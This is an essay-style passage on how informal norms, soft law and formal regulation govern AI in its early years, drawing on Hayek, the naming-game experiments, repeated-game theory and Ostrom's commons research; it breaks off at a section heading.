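# Organic norms and formal rules in the early years of AI

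## What organic norms and formal rules are

An organic norm is a rule of behaviour that grew out of many people's separate choices, without anyone drafting it for the group. People keep it because they expect others to keep it and to disapprove of those who don't. A formal rule is one that an authority, usually a legislature or a regulator, has written and backed with official penalties. New technologies usually spread before anyone has written formal rules for them, and in the meantime informal norms govern much of how people use them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has largely followed that pattern since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language.

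Take disclosure. By May 2023 scientists had come to expect a declaration from colleagues who had used ChatGPT to tidy the prose of a paper. No parliament had asked for this. Baronchelli (2023), in *Shaping New Norms for Artificial Intelligence*, called it an "informal norm" and worried that journals would consolidate it at the expense of authors whose first language isn't English. (Some journals were already writing policies of their own, so "nobody decreed it" holds for the practice as a whole and not for every corner of it.)

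Three years later, a related legal duty took effect in the European Union under Article 50 of its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, companies that make or use AI have had to label content that looks authentic but is not, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. This duty is narrower than the scientists' norm in one respect. The European Commission has explained that firms need not automatically mark everything they draft with AI, according to *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze automat textele realizate cu AI*, a report by the Romanian news outlet Capital. Colleagues may therefore expect a researcher to declare that a chatbot fixed a paper's grammar, even though the EU rule probably doesn't require it.

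### The terms

Organic norms are a kind of social norm, a class that also includes rules that a persuasive person set out to promote. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson defines social norms as rules enforced by people other than agents of the state, who impose social sanctions on offenders. A sanction here is any penalty for breaking a rule, from gossip and exclusion up to a fine. Anomaly and Brennan, in *Social Norms, the Invisible Hand, and the Law*, add that enough members of the group must believe they ought to follow the rule, though most need not actually follow it. Armies, for example, have norms of heroism because soldiers judge one another by them, even though few soldiers are heroes. Similarly, a profession can have a norm of declaring AI help even if many of its members ignore it.

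A convention is a norm that each person wants to keep as long as others do, such as which side of the road to drive on. Anomaly and Brennan illustrate the idea with two members of a tribe who must settle on a way to get rid of animal carcasses. If both burn them, one gets a benefit of 20 and the other 25. Whoever switches method alone drops to 10 or less, so burning persists without enforcement, even though both would do better by burying the carcasses, which would bring them 35 and 30. Material payoffs alone can sustain an arrangement like this, but it may dissolve if the payoffs change. Once people also think badly of anyone who departs from the practice, their disapproval helps sustain it too.

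Soft law differs from organic norms because somebody drafts it. It consists of written standards, codes and guidelines that no court enforces. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* (2020) gives as AI examples the Asilomar AI Principles, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute developed, and a detailed governance framework from the government of Singapore. By June 2020, one inventory listed more than 150 sets of AI guidelines.

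A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by a company, often drafted with a government, and is a kind of soft law. It can feel informal because no one goes to court over it, but unlike an organic norm, it has wording that some people negotiated and others signed. A company can also formally withdraw from it. In May 2023, for example, it was announced that Twitter would leave the EU's voluntary code against misinformation. There is no way to resign from an organic norm, so someone who no longer wants to follow it can only breach it and put up with what other people think.

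Writers on AI often group all these together. Gasser (2024), in *Governing AI With Intelligence*, uses "AI norms" for statutory duties, ethics principles and even subsidies, and Baronchelli deliberately extends the word to cover laws. This broad usage is reasonable in a survey of everything that shapes AI, but it causes confusion when the question is whether norms can take the place of law. A broken company pledge is then mistaken for evidence that organic norms fail, and a well-kept custom among programmers for evidence that pledges hold.

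### Origin, form and enforcement

Part of the confusion comes from failing to separate where a rule came from, whether it is written down, and who punishes a breach. Real rules about AI combine these features in different ways, so they don't divide neatly into unwritten customs enforced by gossip and written laws enforced by officials.

| Rule | Where it came from | Written? | Who punishes a breach |
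|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring that a chatbot polished a scientific paper | Separate choices by authors and journals | Partly; some journals have policies | Colleagues, by disapproval; editors, where a policy exists |
| No AI program may be listed as an author | Publishers, including Springer, *Science* and *JAMA* | Yes | Editors, who can refuse the paper |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework | A government | Yes | No official; at most, customers and partners |
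| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Experts working for the European Commission; companies choose whether to sign | Yes | Critics of the company; officials only through the AI Act itself |
| Labels under Article 50 of the AI Act | The EU's legislature | Yes | Public authorities, with fines |

Singapore's government backs its framework but attaches no penalty to it. Publishers back their ban on AI authors with a penalty that would matter to a working scientist. The ban is an example of private governance, in which bodies outside the state make rules and check that they are followed.

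The code of practice is the oddest of the five because it shows that a written document can work like a convention. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, describes a July 2026 meeting where the code's signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. Under such a clause, a developer may consider deploying unsafe models if its competitors start doing so, which means it promises restraint only as long as others show it. The Commission's AI Office answered that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

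### Grown and made institutions

The idea that some institutions grow while people make others is much older than AI. The Austrian economist Carl Menger gave the classic account of it in 1883. Some institutions, Menger wrote, have a "pragmatic" origin: the members of a society agreed on them or a legislature enacted them. We can explain these by finding out what their founders wanted, what means they had and what stood in their way. Other institutions, such as language, markets and money, have an "organic" origin. They arose largely as unintended results of people pursuing their own ends, so they have no founders whose intentions could explain them. Menger thought that perhaps the most curious problem in social science was how institutions that serve the common good can arise without a common will to create them.

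Menger criticised scholars who called the process "organic" without explaining how it worked. Calling it organic also doesn't show whether the result is any good. Menger thought that an institution could grow without design and still be shaped by legislation. In this account, money began without the state, and states later improved it by recognising and regulating it, much as statutes improved customary rights. Lawyers use the term "codification" for turning an existing practice into a formal rule.

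Friedrich Hayek, an economist of the same school, extended the distinction from institutions to whole patterns of social life. *Kinds of Order in Society* (Hayek, 1981), an essay first printed in the 1960s, contrasts an organization, which somebody arranges according to a plan, with a spontaneous order, which results from human action but not from anyone's design. Hayek later used the Greek words *taxis* for an organization and *cosmos* for a spontaneous order. The essay illustrates spontaneous order with a crystal. Nobody can build a crystal by setting each molecule in place, but a chemist can create the conditions in which one forms, without being able to choose where any given molecule ends up. Similarly, a spontaneous order in society can draw on the knowledge of millions of people, more than any planner could gather, and for that reason no one can dictate its details.

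Hayek did not oppose formal rules. He argued that people must be made to obey some rules, because each person would gain by ignoring them while the order depends on general obedience. He also allowed that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on rules that somebody designed. In traffic, for example, a legislature writes the highway code, but no one plans the resulting flow of cars. So whether a rule was designed is also a separate question from whether the pattern it produces was designed.

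Hayek's followers also now disagree about what counts as a spontaneous order. In *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science* (2025), diZerega argues that democracy is one but that language and common law are not, since they lack a simple, standard signal such as a price. The dispute matters little for AI, but it is a reason to ask how a particular norm arose and to put less weight on the label.

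Anomaly and Brennan call the opposition between bottom-up norms and top-down law "too stark". They argue that laws in a representative government emerge from the dealings of many politicians and voters, none of whom can impose a result alone, and that these people follow norms while they legislate.

### Baronchelli's three routes

Baronchelli classifies AI norms by who, if anyone, establishes them. A formal authority, such as a government, can impose a norm. An informal authority, such as a publisher or a university, can propose one and enforce it within its own organization. A norm can also emerge spontaneously, as the unintended consequence of individuals trying to coordinate with the people around them. Only norms that emerge this way are organic in the strict sense. Governments produce formal rules, and informal authorities mostly produce soft law and private governance.

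Each route has a weakness. Governments must regulate a technology whose abilities they can't foresee, and they depend for expertise on companies with a stake in the outcome. Baronchelli notes that OpenAI published a call for public oversight of the most powerful AI on 23 May 2023 and threatened two days later to leave Europe if the EU regulated too heavily. Universities and publishers have to act at once, since students start using a new tool the day it appears. They write rules for the tool as it stands and rewrite them later, so a student can meet contradictory rules during one degree.

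Spontaneous norms avoid the drafting problem, but no one checks their quality. In the models and experiments that Baronchelli cites, a single norm can suddenly become dominant after a long period of competition, and it is not necessarily the best one available.

Formal rules can also give rise to organic norms. Baronchelli expects many institutions to copy whichever one moved first or has the most prestige. If a hundred journals each adapt a famous journal's disclosure policy, each policy is written deliberately, but no one designed the standard they now share. That standard is organic at the level of the profession, though it involved little of the patient trial and error that people often assume when they hear that a norm has evolved.

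### Why the order in time matters

A technology keeps changing while norms and laws form around it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the dilemma this creates in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," because no one yet knows enough about a new technology's effects to justify steering it. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

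Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled, and *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recovers the remedies that people who cite his dilemma tend to skip. A society can keep several technical options open to avoid relying on one, and it can favour decisions that it will be able to correct. Regulation has also worked better than the dilemma alone suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often lagged and then caught up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up. But the article counts catching up as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, a description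 that fits general-purpose AI well.

The pacing problem is the complaint that law moves more slowly than technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, put it in roughly those words in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The AI Act is an example. Verfassungsblog (2023) recounts that the Commission's 2021 draft did not define general-purpose AI and dealt only with systems built for specific purposes. ChatGPT then gained 100 million users in two months, while the draft was still under negotiation.

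Finished rules can become outdated just as quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to rules under which models need extra care if their training used more than a set amount of computing. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by using more computing when it answers, which such a threshold doesn't count.

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma as nearly the same. They overlap, but faster lawmaking would solve only the pacing problem. Collingridge's difficulty is that lawmakers don't know which law to pass, however quickly they could pass it. Some experts also doubt that law always lags behind technology. One respondent to an expert survey on European AI policy, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), called this "an old argument and not universally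 true".

Norms also have a pacing problem, so they may not fill the gap that slow law leaves. Baronchelli starts from the premise that AI develops much faster than norms usually form.

### The question

Two questions follow, and they need different evidence. One is whether norms can come first, with people settling on shared rules for AI before any authority writes them. The disclosure norm among scientists suggests that this happens at least sometimes. The other is whether norms can suffice until formal rules arrive, which is much more demanding. Norms would have to keep the harm done in the meantime small enough, or reversible enough, that the formal rules still come in time to matter.

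"Before formal rules" means before there are rules written for a particular use of AI, and this period ends at different times for different uses. In the EU, it ended for labels in August 2026, but *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the AI Act's penalties for "high-risk" uses remained on hold. Other law always applies during this period. In the United States, AEI's *The Value of Waiting* counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law and a body of court cases.

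People who have considered how to govern AI in its early years tend to take one of three positions. Some would let norms lead and have legislatures hold back from making new rules for a technology they don't yet understand. This is consistent with the warning in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) against rushing "to govern the new." Others would set formal rules early, before AI is too entrenched to change, and revise them as evidence comes in. This is close to the proactive governance that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) draws from Collingridge. Still others would let informal standards guide the technology first and then write the ones that work well into law, a sequence that Brookings recommended for soft law in 2020.

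## How norms form without a designer and why people keep them

Anyone who wants norms rather than formal rules to lead has to believe that people can settle on shared rules without anyone drafting them, and that enough people will keep those rules even when it is against their interests. Physicists, economists and political scientists have studied both questions for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Norms form more easily than one might expect, at least among people who want to agree. Getting people to keep them is harder, and depends on quantities that vary a great deal from case to case.

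### The naming game

The naming game is a simple model of how a convention can form without a designer. It imagines a population that needs a name for some object, has no leader and no dictionary, and can only talk in pairs. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, sets out a version with very few rules:

1. Everyone starts with an empty list of names.
2. At each step, chance picks two people, one to speak and one to listen.
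3. The speaker says a name taken at random from their own list. A speaker whose list is empty invents one.
4. If the listener's list already contains that name, the exchange succeeds, and both people delete every other name they hold.
5. If it doesn't, the exchange fails, and the listener adds the name to their list.

Suppose Ann has an empty list, so she invents "tib" and says it to Ben, who remembers it. Elsewhere, Cleo invents "mog" and says it to Dev. Ben then meets Cleo and says "tib", which she has never heard, so she adds it to her list after "mog". When Ann later says "tib" to Cleo, it is already on Cleo's list, so Cleo drops "mog". Dev is now the only person who still uses "mog", and everyone Dev could listen to says "tib". The group has almost settled on "tib", whose only advantage was that Ben, and not Cleo, happened to speak when the two of them met.

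A large population goes through three stages. At first most lists are empty, so people keep inventing names until there are about half as many names as people. The names then spread, mainly through failed exchanges, and everyone's list gets longer. Few exchanges succeed at this stage because two people's lists seldom overlap. Finally everyone adopts one name and the others disappear.

*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, by Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, explains why the last stage is abrupt. A common name is more likely than a rare one to reach a listener who already knows it, and after each success both people drop every other name from their lists. A name with a small lead therefore succeeds more often, which increases its lead. With N people, the number of exchanges grows roughly as N^1.5 for the whole process but only as N^1.25 for the final switch.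 A larger population therefore stays undecided for longer, but the switch looks more sudden because it takes up a smaller share of the total time. If the population is ten times larger, that share is a little over half as large.

In this model, the group is also certain to agree eventually. From any starting point, one person could by chance speak twice to each of the others and use the same name every time. A listener who lacked the name would learn it the first time and drop all other names the second time. This is very unlikely in a large group but always possible, so given unlimited time the group must reach agreement, whether in this way or another. Once everyone holds the same single name, the rules provide no way to change it.

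That proof gives no useful estimate of how long agreement takes. The time depends on who talks to whom. If people stand in a line and talk only to their neighbours, it grows with the cube of the population.

### Naming games with real people

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) ran a close variant of the naming game with people online. In each round, two participants saw a photograph of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each then saw what the other had typed, and the computer moved them on to another partner. Participants didn't know how many people were playing and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. Earlier experiments had typically rewarded group-wide agreement or shown players what the whole group was choosing, but an undesigned norm has to form without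 such help.

Centola and Baronchelli varied who could meet whom. In groups of 24, some players only met the same four neighbours in a chain, some only met the same four people scattered at random through the group, and some could meet anyone. Players with fixed partners started well, and some of the chain groups were matching half the time by round 4. But after 25 rounds they still matched less than 75% of the time, and no name ever reached more than 45% of a chain group. Groups where anyone could meet anyone did worse in the early rounds, but one name passed 60% of the group by round 12 and everybody was using it by rounds 20 to 22. The pattern held when Centola and Baronchelli doubled the groups to 48. The Durango Herald put the study's population at almost 100.

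The early failures seem to have helped, because people who keep dealing with the same partners soon find a name that works locally and then have little reason to give it up. A profession of tight cliques might therefore look orderly sooner than one whose members mix freely, but take much longer to reach a single norm.

This is limited evidence, because the players had no stake in which name won. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* (2021), by contrast, describes a model of opinions in which local coordination never produced agreement unless institutions also had some influence. The paper also warns against generalising from one kind of convention to another, since researchers have studied words, drawings and opinions. A rule about what a scientist ought to disclose is probably more like an opinion than a name for a face.

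### How a minority can overturn a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied what it takes to change a convention everyone already follows. They put 194 people into 10 groups of 20 to 30 and had each group play the naming task until all its members used the same name. They then added confederates, who worked for the experimenters and pushed a new name. The confederates' share of the group ranged from somewhat above 15% to somewhat below 35%.

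When confederates made up less than 25% of a group, they failed every time. A few ordinary players switched but later switched back, and by the last round only 6% on average were using the new name. At 25% and above, a majority in every group adopted the new name, and between 72% and 100% were using it at the end. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

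Centola and colleagues' explanation is that people go by recent experience. Their model, in which each player remembers roughly the last dozen partners and picks the name most likely to match, predicted 80% of the choices. If confederates are a quarter of the group, some players will by chance meet many of them in a row and switch to the new name. Other players then meet these converts and remember them as further evidence for the new name. With fewer confederates, converts go back to the old name before they have recruited anyone.

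Centola and colleagues warn against generalising the 25% figure. In their model, the threshold is higher when people have longer memories, though it stays well below half. Earlier estimates of the critical mass, the share of a group that must hold to a new norm before the rest switch, ran from 10% to 40%. The players also had no emotional attachment to the old name. The model predicts that a bias towards the status quo would raise the threshold only slightly, but the experiment with these ten groups didn't test this. So the experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but weak evidence about where one would lie in, say, a profession where people have built careers on the old way of doing things.

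A norm can look organic to nearly everyone who follows it and still have had an organiser. The experimenters arranged the change of name, but to an ordinary player it would have looked spontaneous. Centola and colleagues point to research arguing that the Chinese government has used small groups of motivated people to shift conversations on social media in much the same way.

### Why the winner need not be the best

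Nothing in the naming game favours a better name over a worse one. Baronchelli accepts that a very large difference in usefulness between two norms might decide which one a group adopts, but expects ordinary differences to have little effect.

Once a convention is established, people may keep it even when they could use an easier one. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026), pairs of people played a colour-matching game on touch screens. The pairs settled on arbitrary rankings of the colours, which they used to decide what to choose when two colours appeared together. They kept using these rankings even when the experimenters let them see each other's screens, which made a potentially simpler strategy available. The experimenters then paired experienced players with newcomers. These pairs formed a convention faster, but not the one the experienced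 player had used before, so people seem to have carried over a general skill at coordinating rather than a specific convention.

This is harmless for colours, but Anomaly and Brennan use the phrase "norm traps" for cases where a destructive norm makes nearly everyone worse off. Some of these norms were useful when they began, and others benefit one group at the expense of another. Outsiders can't easily tell when a society is about to abandon one. According to *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, researchers have lacked the experimental data to compare rival models of when that happens.

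### When keeping a norm pays

In the naming game, nobody gains by using a different name from everyone else. But people can gain by breaking many other important norms. For example, any fisher who takes more than the customary catch does better that day if the others hold back.

Game theorists model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose whether to keep a norm or cheat. If both keep it, each gets a payoff R. If both cheat, each gets a smaller payoff, P. If only one cheats, the cheater gets the largest payoff, T, and the other gets the smallest. Each party therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the two meet only once, both cheat and get P, although they could have had R.

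Repeated dealings change the calculation because each party can punish the other in later rounds. Suppose both keep the norm until one discovers a breach, after which both cheat forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight someone gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It lies between 0 and 1, and is low for people who are impatient or expect the relationship to end soon. Let k be the number of rounds someone can cheat before the other party finds out.

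Keeping the norm for ever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Cheating is worth T for k rounds and P in every round after that:

T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ).

Keeping the norm pays if it is worth at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δᵏ(T − P), which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what a cheater gains per round while undetected, and the denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls on discovery. The table below uses R = 3 and P = 1. Its last column gives the average number of dealings between the two parties if δ is purely the chance that they will deal with each other again.

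| Payoff from cheating alone (T) | Rounds before discovery (k) | Smallest δ at which keeping the norm pays | Average number of dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 | 9 or 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.97 | 36 |

A bigger prize and slower detection each weaken the norm considerably, and together they weaken it much more than either does alone. As T grows without limit, the fraction approaches 1, and no realistic amount of patience is enough to sustain the norm. A norm can therefore hold for years under small temptations and then fail at the first large one, even though people are no less honest.

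The calculation is simplified. It assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If they did, they would have no reason to hold back in that round, so they would have no reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the start. It also assumes that nobody mistakes an accident for a breach and that retaliation never ends. Endless retaliation is the harshest punishment available inside the game, so the figures in the table are minimums. A group that forgives will need more patient members or an additional penalty.

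Real groups seem to forgive. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), the Nobel lecture of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes a large comparison of case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems. The comparison found no case in which users relied on the "grim trigger", game theorists' name for permanent retaliation. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting which changes weaken a norm than for predicting whether a given group will hold together.

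### Who does the punishing

Groups have other penalties, some of them emotional. Anomaly and Brennan distinguish guilt, which people can feel about a breach that nobody else knows of, from shame, which depends on the belief that others could find out and would disapprove. People who break a norm may also lose standing, receive fewer offers to trade and, at the extreme, face physical threats.

Somebody has to impose the external penalties, though, and that creates a second dilemma. Whoever confronts a cheat bears the whole burden, while the benefit spreads across the group, so everyone would prefer to leave it to someone else. The legal scholar Richard McAdams has argued that esteem avoids this problem. Thinking less of a person takes no effort, and people enjoy gossip so much that they spread news of breaches without being paid. In the formula, gossip shortens k and lowers what a cheat can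 expect afterwards.

Anomaly and Brennan accept most of this argument but don't think it eliminates the problem. Shrewd people can still cheat in private. Disapproval has less effect on people who care little about what others think or who could easily leave the group. If many members regard a norm as outdated, they may not bother to gossip about breaches.

### Ranchers, farmers and fishers

Robert Ellickson's *Order without Law* is the classic study of norms operating alongside a legal system. It describes how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, mostly settled disputes over straying cattle by their own standards of neighbourliness rather than in court. Anomaly and Brennan cite the book for the more general claim that people often turn to norms in day-to-day disputes even when the legal rules are clear. The ranchers' situation fits the formula well because neighbours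 expect to deal with one another for years, a cow in the wrong field is easy to see, and the damage is usually small compared with the value of getting along. But courts and statutes were always available, so the case shows people preferring norms to law and doesn't show how well norms work without it.

Ostrom studied the harder problem of common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where each person's use leaves less for the rest and it is difficult to keep anyone out. People who share these resources often make their own rules for using them, although the standard theory held that they would ruin the resource unless a government or a private owner took charge. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers that Ostrom's colleagues compared, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. A study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal found that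 the ones farmers governed themselves were in better repair, delivered more water and grew more food than the government's. The farmers did better even though they usually built with mud, trees and stones, while aid agencies paid for better engineering on the government's systems.

Ostrom first tried to find the particular rules that made for success and had to give up. The case studies contained 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about how they could use it, with no consistent winners. The systems that had lasted for generations did share some broader features, which Ostrom called design principles:

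1. People know who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
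7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small groups of users sit inside larger ones.

A later review by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás covered more than 100 studies that assessed these principles. Ostrom reports that two-thirds of the studies supported them, finding that robust systems had most of the features and failed systems didn't. Some of the studies that didn't support the principles used a very rigid interpretation of them.

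The Nepali farmers in Ostrom's work held annual meetings, negotiated agreements and appointed monitors. Their rules came from the users and not from the state, but somebody proposed them and others agreed. Ostrom's evidence therefore doesn't show that communities can do without designed rules, though people often cite it to show this. In the terms set out earlier, much of what the farmers did is private governance, supported by organic norms of trust and reciprocity. Ostrom lists such norms among the things that make a group more likely to organise. Even the seventh principle assumes a government, if only one that doesn't interfere.

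### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Field studies can't easily separate the effect of talking from the effect of punishment, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) separated them in an experiment. In each round, eight players received tokens and divided them between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid everyone less as the group overused it. The group earned the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared investment. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64 and earn only 39% of that maximum.

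*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reports the results for players who received 25 tokens a round, which was plenty to overuse the resource.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible yield | Share left after fines and the cost of imposing them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | 21% | no fines |
| Talk once | 55% | no fines |
| Talk before every round | 73% | no fines |
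| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with a system of fines that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could fine each other but not talk ended up worse off than players who had no fines at all. They fined each other far more than the theory predicted, and a few of the fines appear to have been revenge on players who had done nothing wrong. Players did much better when they could only talk, even though promises weren't binding and every decision was anonymous.

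Talking evidently did more than help players work out the best strategy. When another experimenter, Moir, told players the best strategy outright, their behaviour changed for just one round. Talking also let players make promises and, when the totals showed that somebody had cheated, scold the culprit without knowing who it was.

The size of the temptation also mattered, as the formula predicts. With repeated talk, players reached 99% of the possible yield when they had 10 tokens a round, but only 73% when they had 25. Ostrom likens this to the difference between farmers cutting trees with handsaws and farmers using chainsaws.

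The 90% in the bottom row comes from groups that chose to adopt fines, and those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with. An experiment with Colombian villagers that Ostrom describes provides separate evidence that it matters who makes the rule. In five villages, people who depended on local forests played a similar game and could talk face to face. In five others, the experimenters announced a regulation that set the ideal amount of harvesting, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for taking too much. The villagers under the regulation harvested more than those who had only talked, so at least in this setting, a formal rule with weak enforcement did worse than an informal understanding.

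### The conditions under which norms hold

Norms are most likely to hold in a small group whose members deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, can bear the burden of punishing breaches, and are harmed themselves when a norm fails. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

The effect of group size is the most doubtful. In theory small groups cooperate more easily, and many field researchers agree. But studies of irrigation systems, with up to 300 users in one study and 475 in another, found no relation between size and performance, and among forest users in India, moderately sized groups could afford more monitoring than small ones. Ostrom suspects that performance first rises with size and then falls. Size probably matters mostly because it affects other things, such as how quickly news of a breach spreads and how many people can share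 the cost of a monitor.

Repeated dealings are a better supported explanation of why people keep norms. Local fishers who expect their grandchildren to fish the same bay have good reason to protect it. Industrial fishing companies can exhaust one place and move to the next, and Ostrom describes them as harder to bring into an agreement. They have a low δ in the formula, even if they understand what they are doing.

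For norms to form, people must be able to see both how others behave and what damage is done. Users need reliable, easily obtained signs of the state of a resource, and Ostrom found that groups tend to organise only once they have noticed that it is running short. Each member weighs the expected gain from new rules against the effort of agreeing on them, changing habits and monitoring from then on. Until scarcity is visible, the gain looks too small. Norms therefore start slowly, and people may not adapt in time if conditions change suddenly.

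People can enforce a norm with mild sanctions that are easy to impose. The first penalty shows everyone that people notice cheating, and repeat offenders can face a harsher one. But people also need a reason to watch for cheating. In an irrigation model that Ostrom built with Franz Weissing, farmers kept water theft in check only if whoever caught a thief gained enough to make up for the effort of watching.

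The last condition is that the harm falls on the people who cause it. If two factories pour waste into a river and their owners live upstream, the damage falls on people downstream instead. Suppose each factory earns 3 if both clean up their waste and 4 if neither does. P is now larger than R, so the fraction in the formula is larger than 1 and no amount of patience will make restraint worthwhile. Having only a few factories that deal with each other daily and watch each other closely would not help the people downstream, and it might even make it easier for the owners to keep up a norm of silence about the waste. Where one group's activities affect others, Ostrom sees a role for outside authorities, either in helping the groups settle their conflicts or in governing the resource more actively. Ostrom thinks the old theory of inevitable overuse comes closest to the truth for ocean fisheries,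 the atmosphere and other global commons.

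## The case for letting norms lead

People who would let norms lead argue that in a technology's early years, norms backed by ordinary law do less damage than the special rules a legislature could write at that point. They don't have to show that norms work everywhere, because a norm with obvious gaps may still be better than a statute whose drafters guessed wrong.

Advocates of letting norms lead agree more on what legislatures should avoid than on what should happen instead. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, relies mainly on soft law. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), he calls it "our second-best option" in a country whose Congress rarely passes technology laws. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison, in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* (2025), combine soft law with private governance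 and would place both within a federal system. In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Gregory Dickinson relies on judges. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, makes the broadest claim. On The Federalist's podcast *Can Government Keep Up With Big Tech* (2021), he said that "there's very little we actually can control and that's okay", because much of the world's order comes from individuals acting with no one in charge.

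Some of them distrust even soft law when politicians help to write it. In *Too Much Order, Too Soon* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Jeffrey Depp objects to a non-binding "term sheet" on AI between the White House and industry, arguing that it could give companies "the wrong kind of certainty". Much of what this camp defends is not strictly organic, and its four main arguments support organic norms to different degrees.

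### Scattered knowledge

The first argument comes from Hayek:

1. To write a good detailed rule for a new technology, lawmakers need to know how people use it, which risks those people would accept and what they would do if the rule stopped them.
2. That knowledge is scattered among the users. They have never put much of it into words, and some of it doesn't exist until somebody has to choose.
3. Users draw on this knowledge as they adjust to one another, which is how norms form.
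4. So while a technology is new, norms will usually suit it better than detailed legislation.

Dickinson concentrates on the second premise. Legislators who want to regulate self-driving cars could in principle learn what the sensors can do, but not how much risk each person will tolerate or how every community's roads and weather affect the cars. Dickinson also describes buying a house and having to decide how much fire insurance to take out. Nobody, including Dickinson, could have known the answer until the moment of decision. If this is right, collecting more data won't solve the problem, because some of the missing facts don't exist yet.

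The third premise is weaker, because a norm can become common by luck, as names do in the naming game. The people who follow it may have learned that it works, or they may only have copied whoever went first.

The argument also fits some questions about AI better than others. A teacher probably knows better than any ministry which uses of a chatbot help a class. But knowledge of whether a model could help someone build a weapon isn't spread among ordinary users. If anyone knows, it is probably the company that built and tested the model. Dickinson acknowledges that companies know much more than regulators about their own systems, but treats this as a reason for regulators to hold back, because the knowledge is hard to pass on and companies will present it in their own favour. One could equally conclude that the law should make companies disclose what they find.

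### Revising norms and revising laws

The second argument is that mistakes may not last as long in an informal system. Early rules for a new technology will often be wrong, whoever makes them. If people can revise norms and voluntary standards faster than statutes, mistakes in them will do less harm. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. Some of those rules presumably needed no update, so the figures overstate the problem, but they suggest that agencies seldom revisit their rules.

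Legislatures may also fail to pass new statutes. In a 2022 essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer points out that Congress had considered a driverless-car law for several sessions, with support from both parties, but never passed one. Thierer argues that even people who want strict regulation need a backup plan. By 2022, scholars at Arizona State University had counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2016 to 2019. Governments had started 36% of them, and the scholars found wide agreement on values such as transparency and security. But values are easy to agree on, and the count doesn't measure how many organisations changed what they did.

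Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, make a similar case for industry standards but concede that soft law lacks effective enforcement. They add that it can justify bad behaviour faster than formal regulation could. They think it works only if companies have clear incentives to follow it, which Dean Ball's proposal for private governance tries to provide.

Speed is mainly an advantage of soft law. A trade association can amend its code at its next meeting, but nobody has the authority to amend an organic norm. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, small minorities couldn't change even an arbitrary name for a face. An organic norm is probably easy to change while it is still forming. Once it has settled, it may be as hard to change as a statute, and there is no procedure for repealing it.

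### The Locomotive Act of 1865

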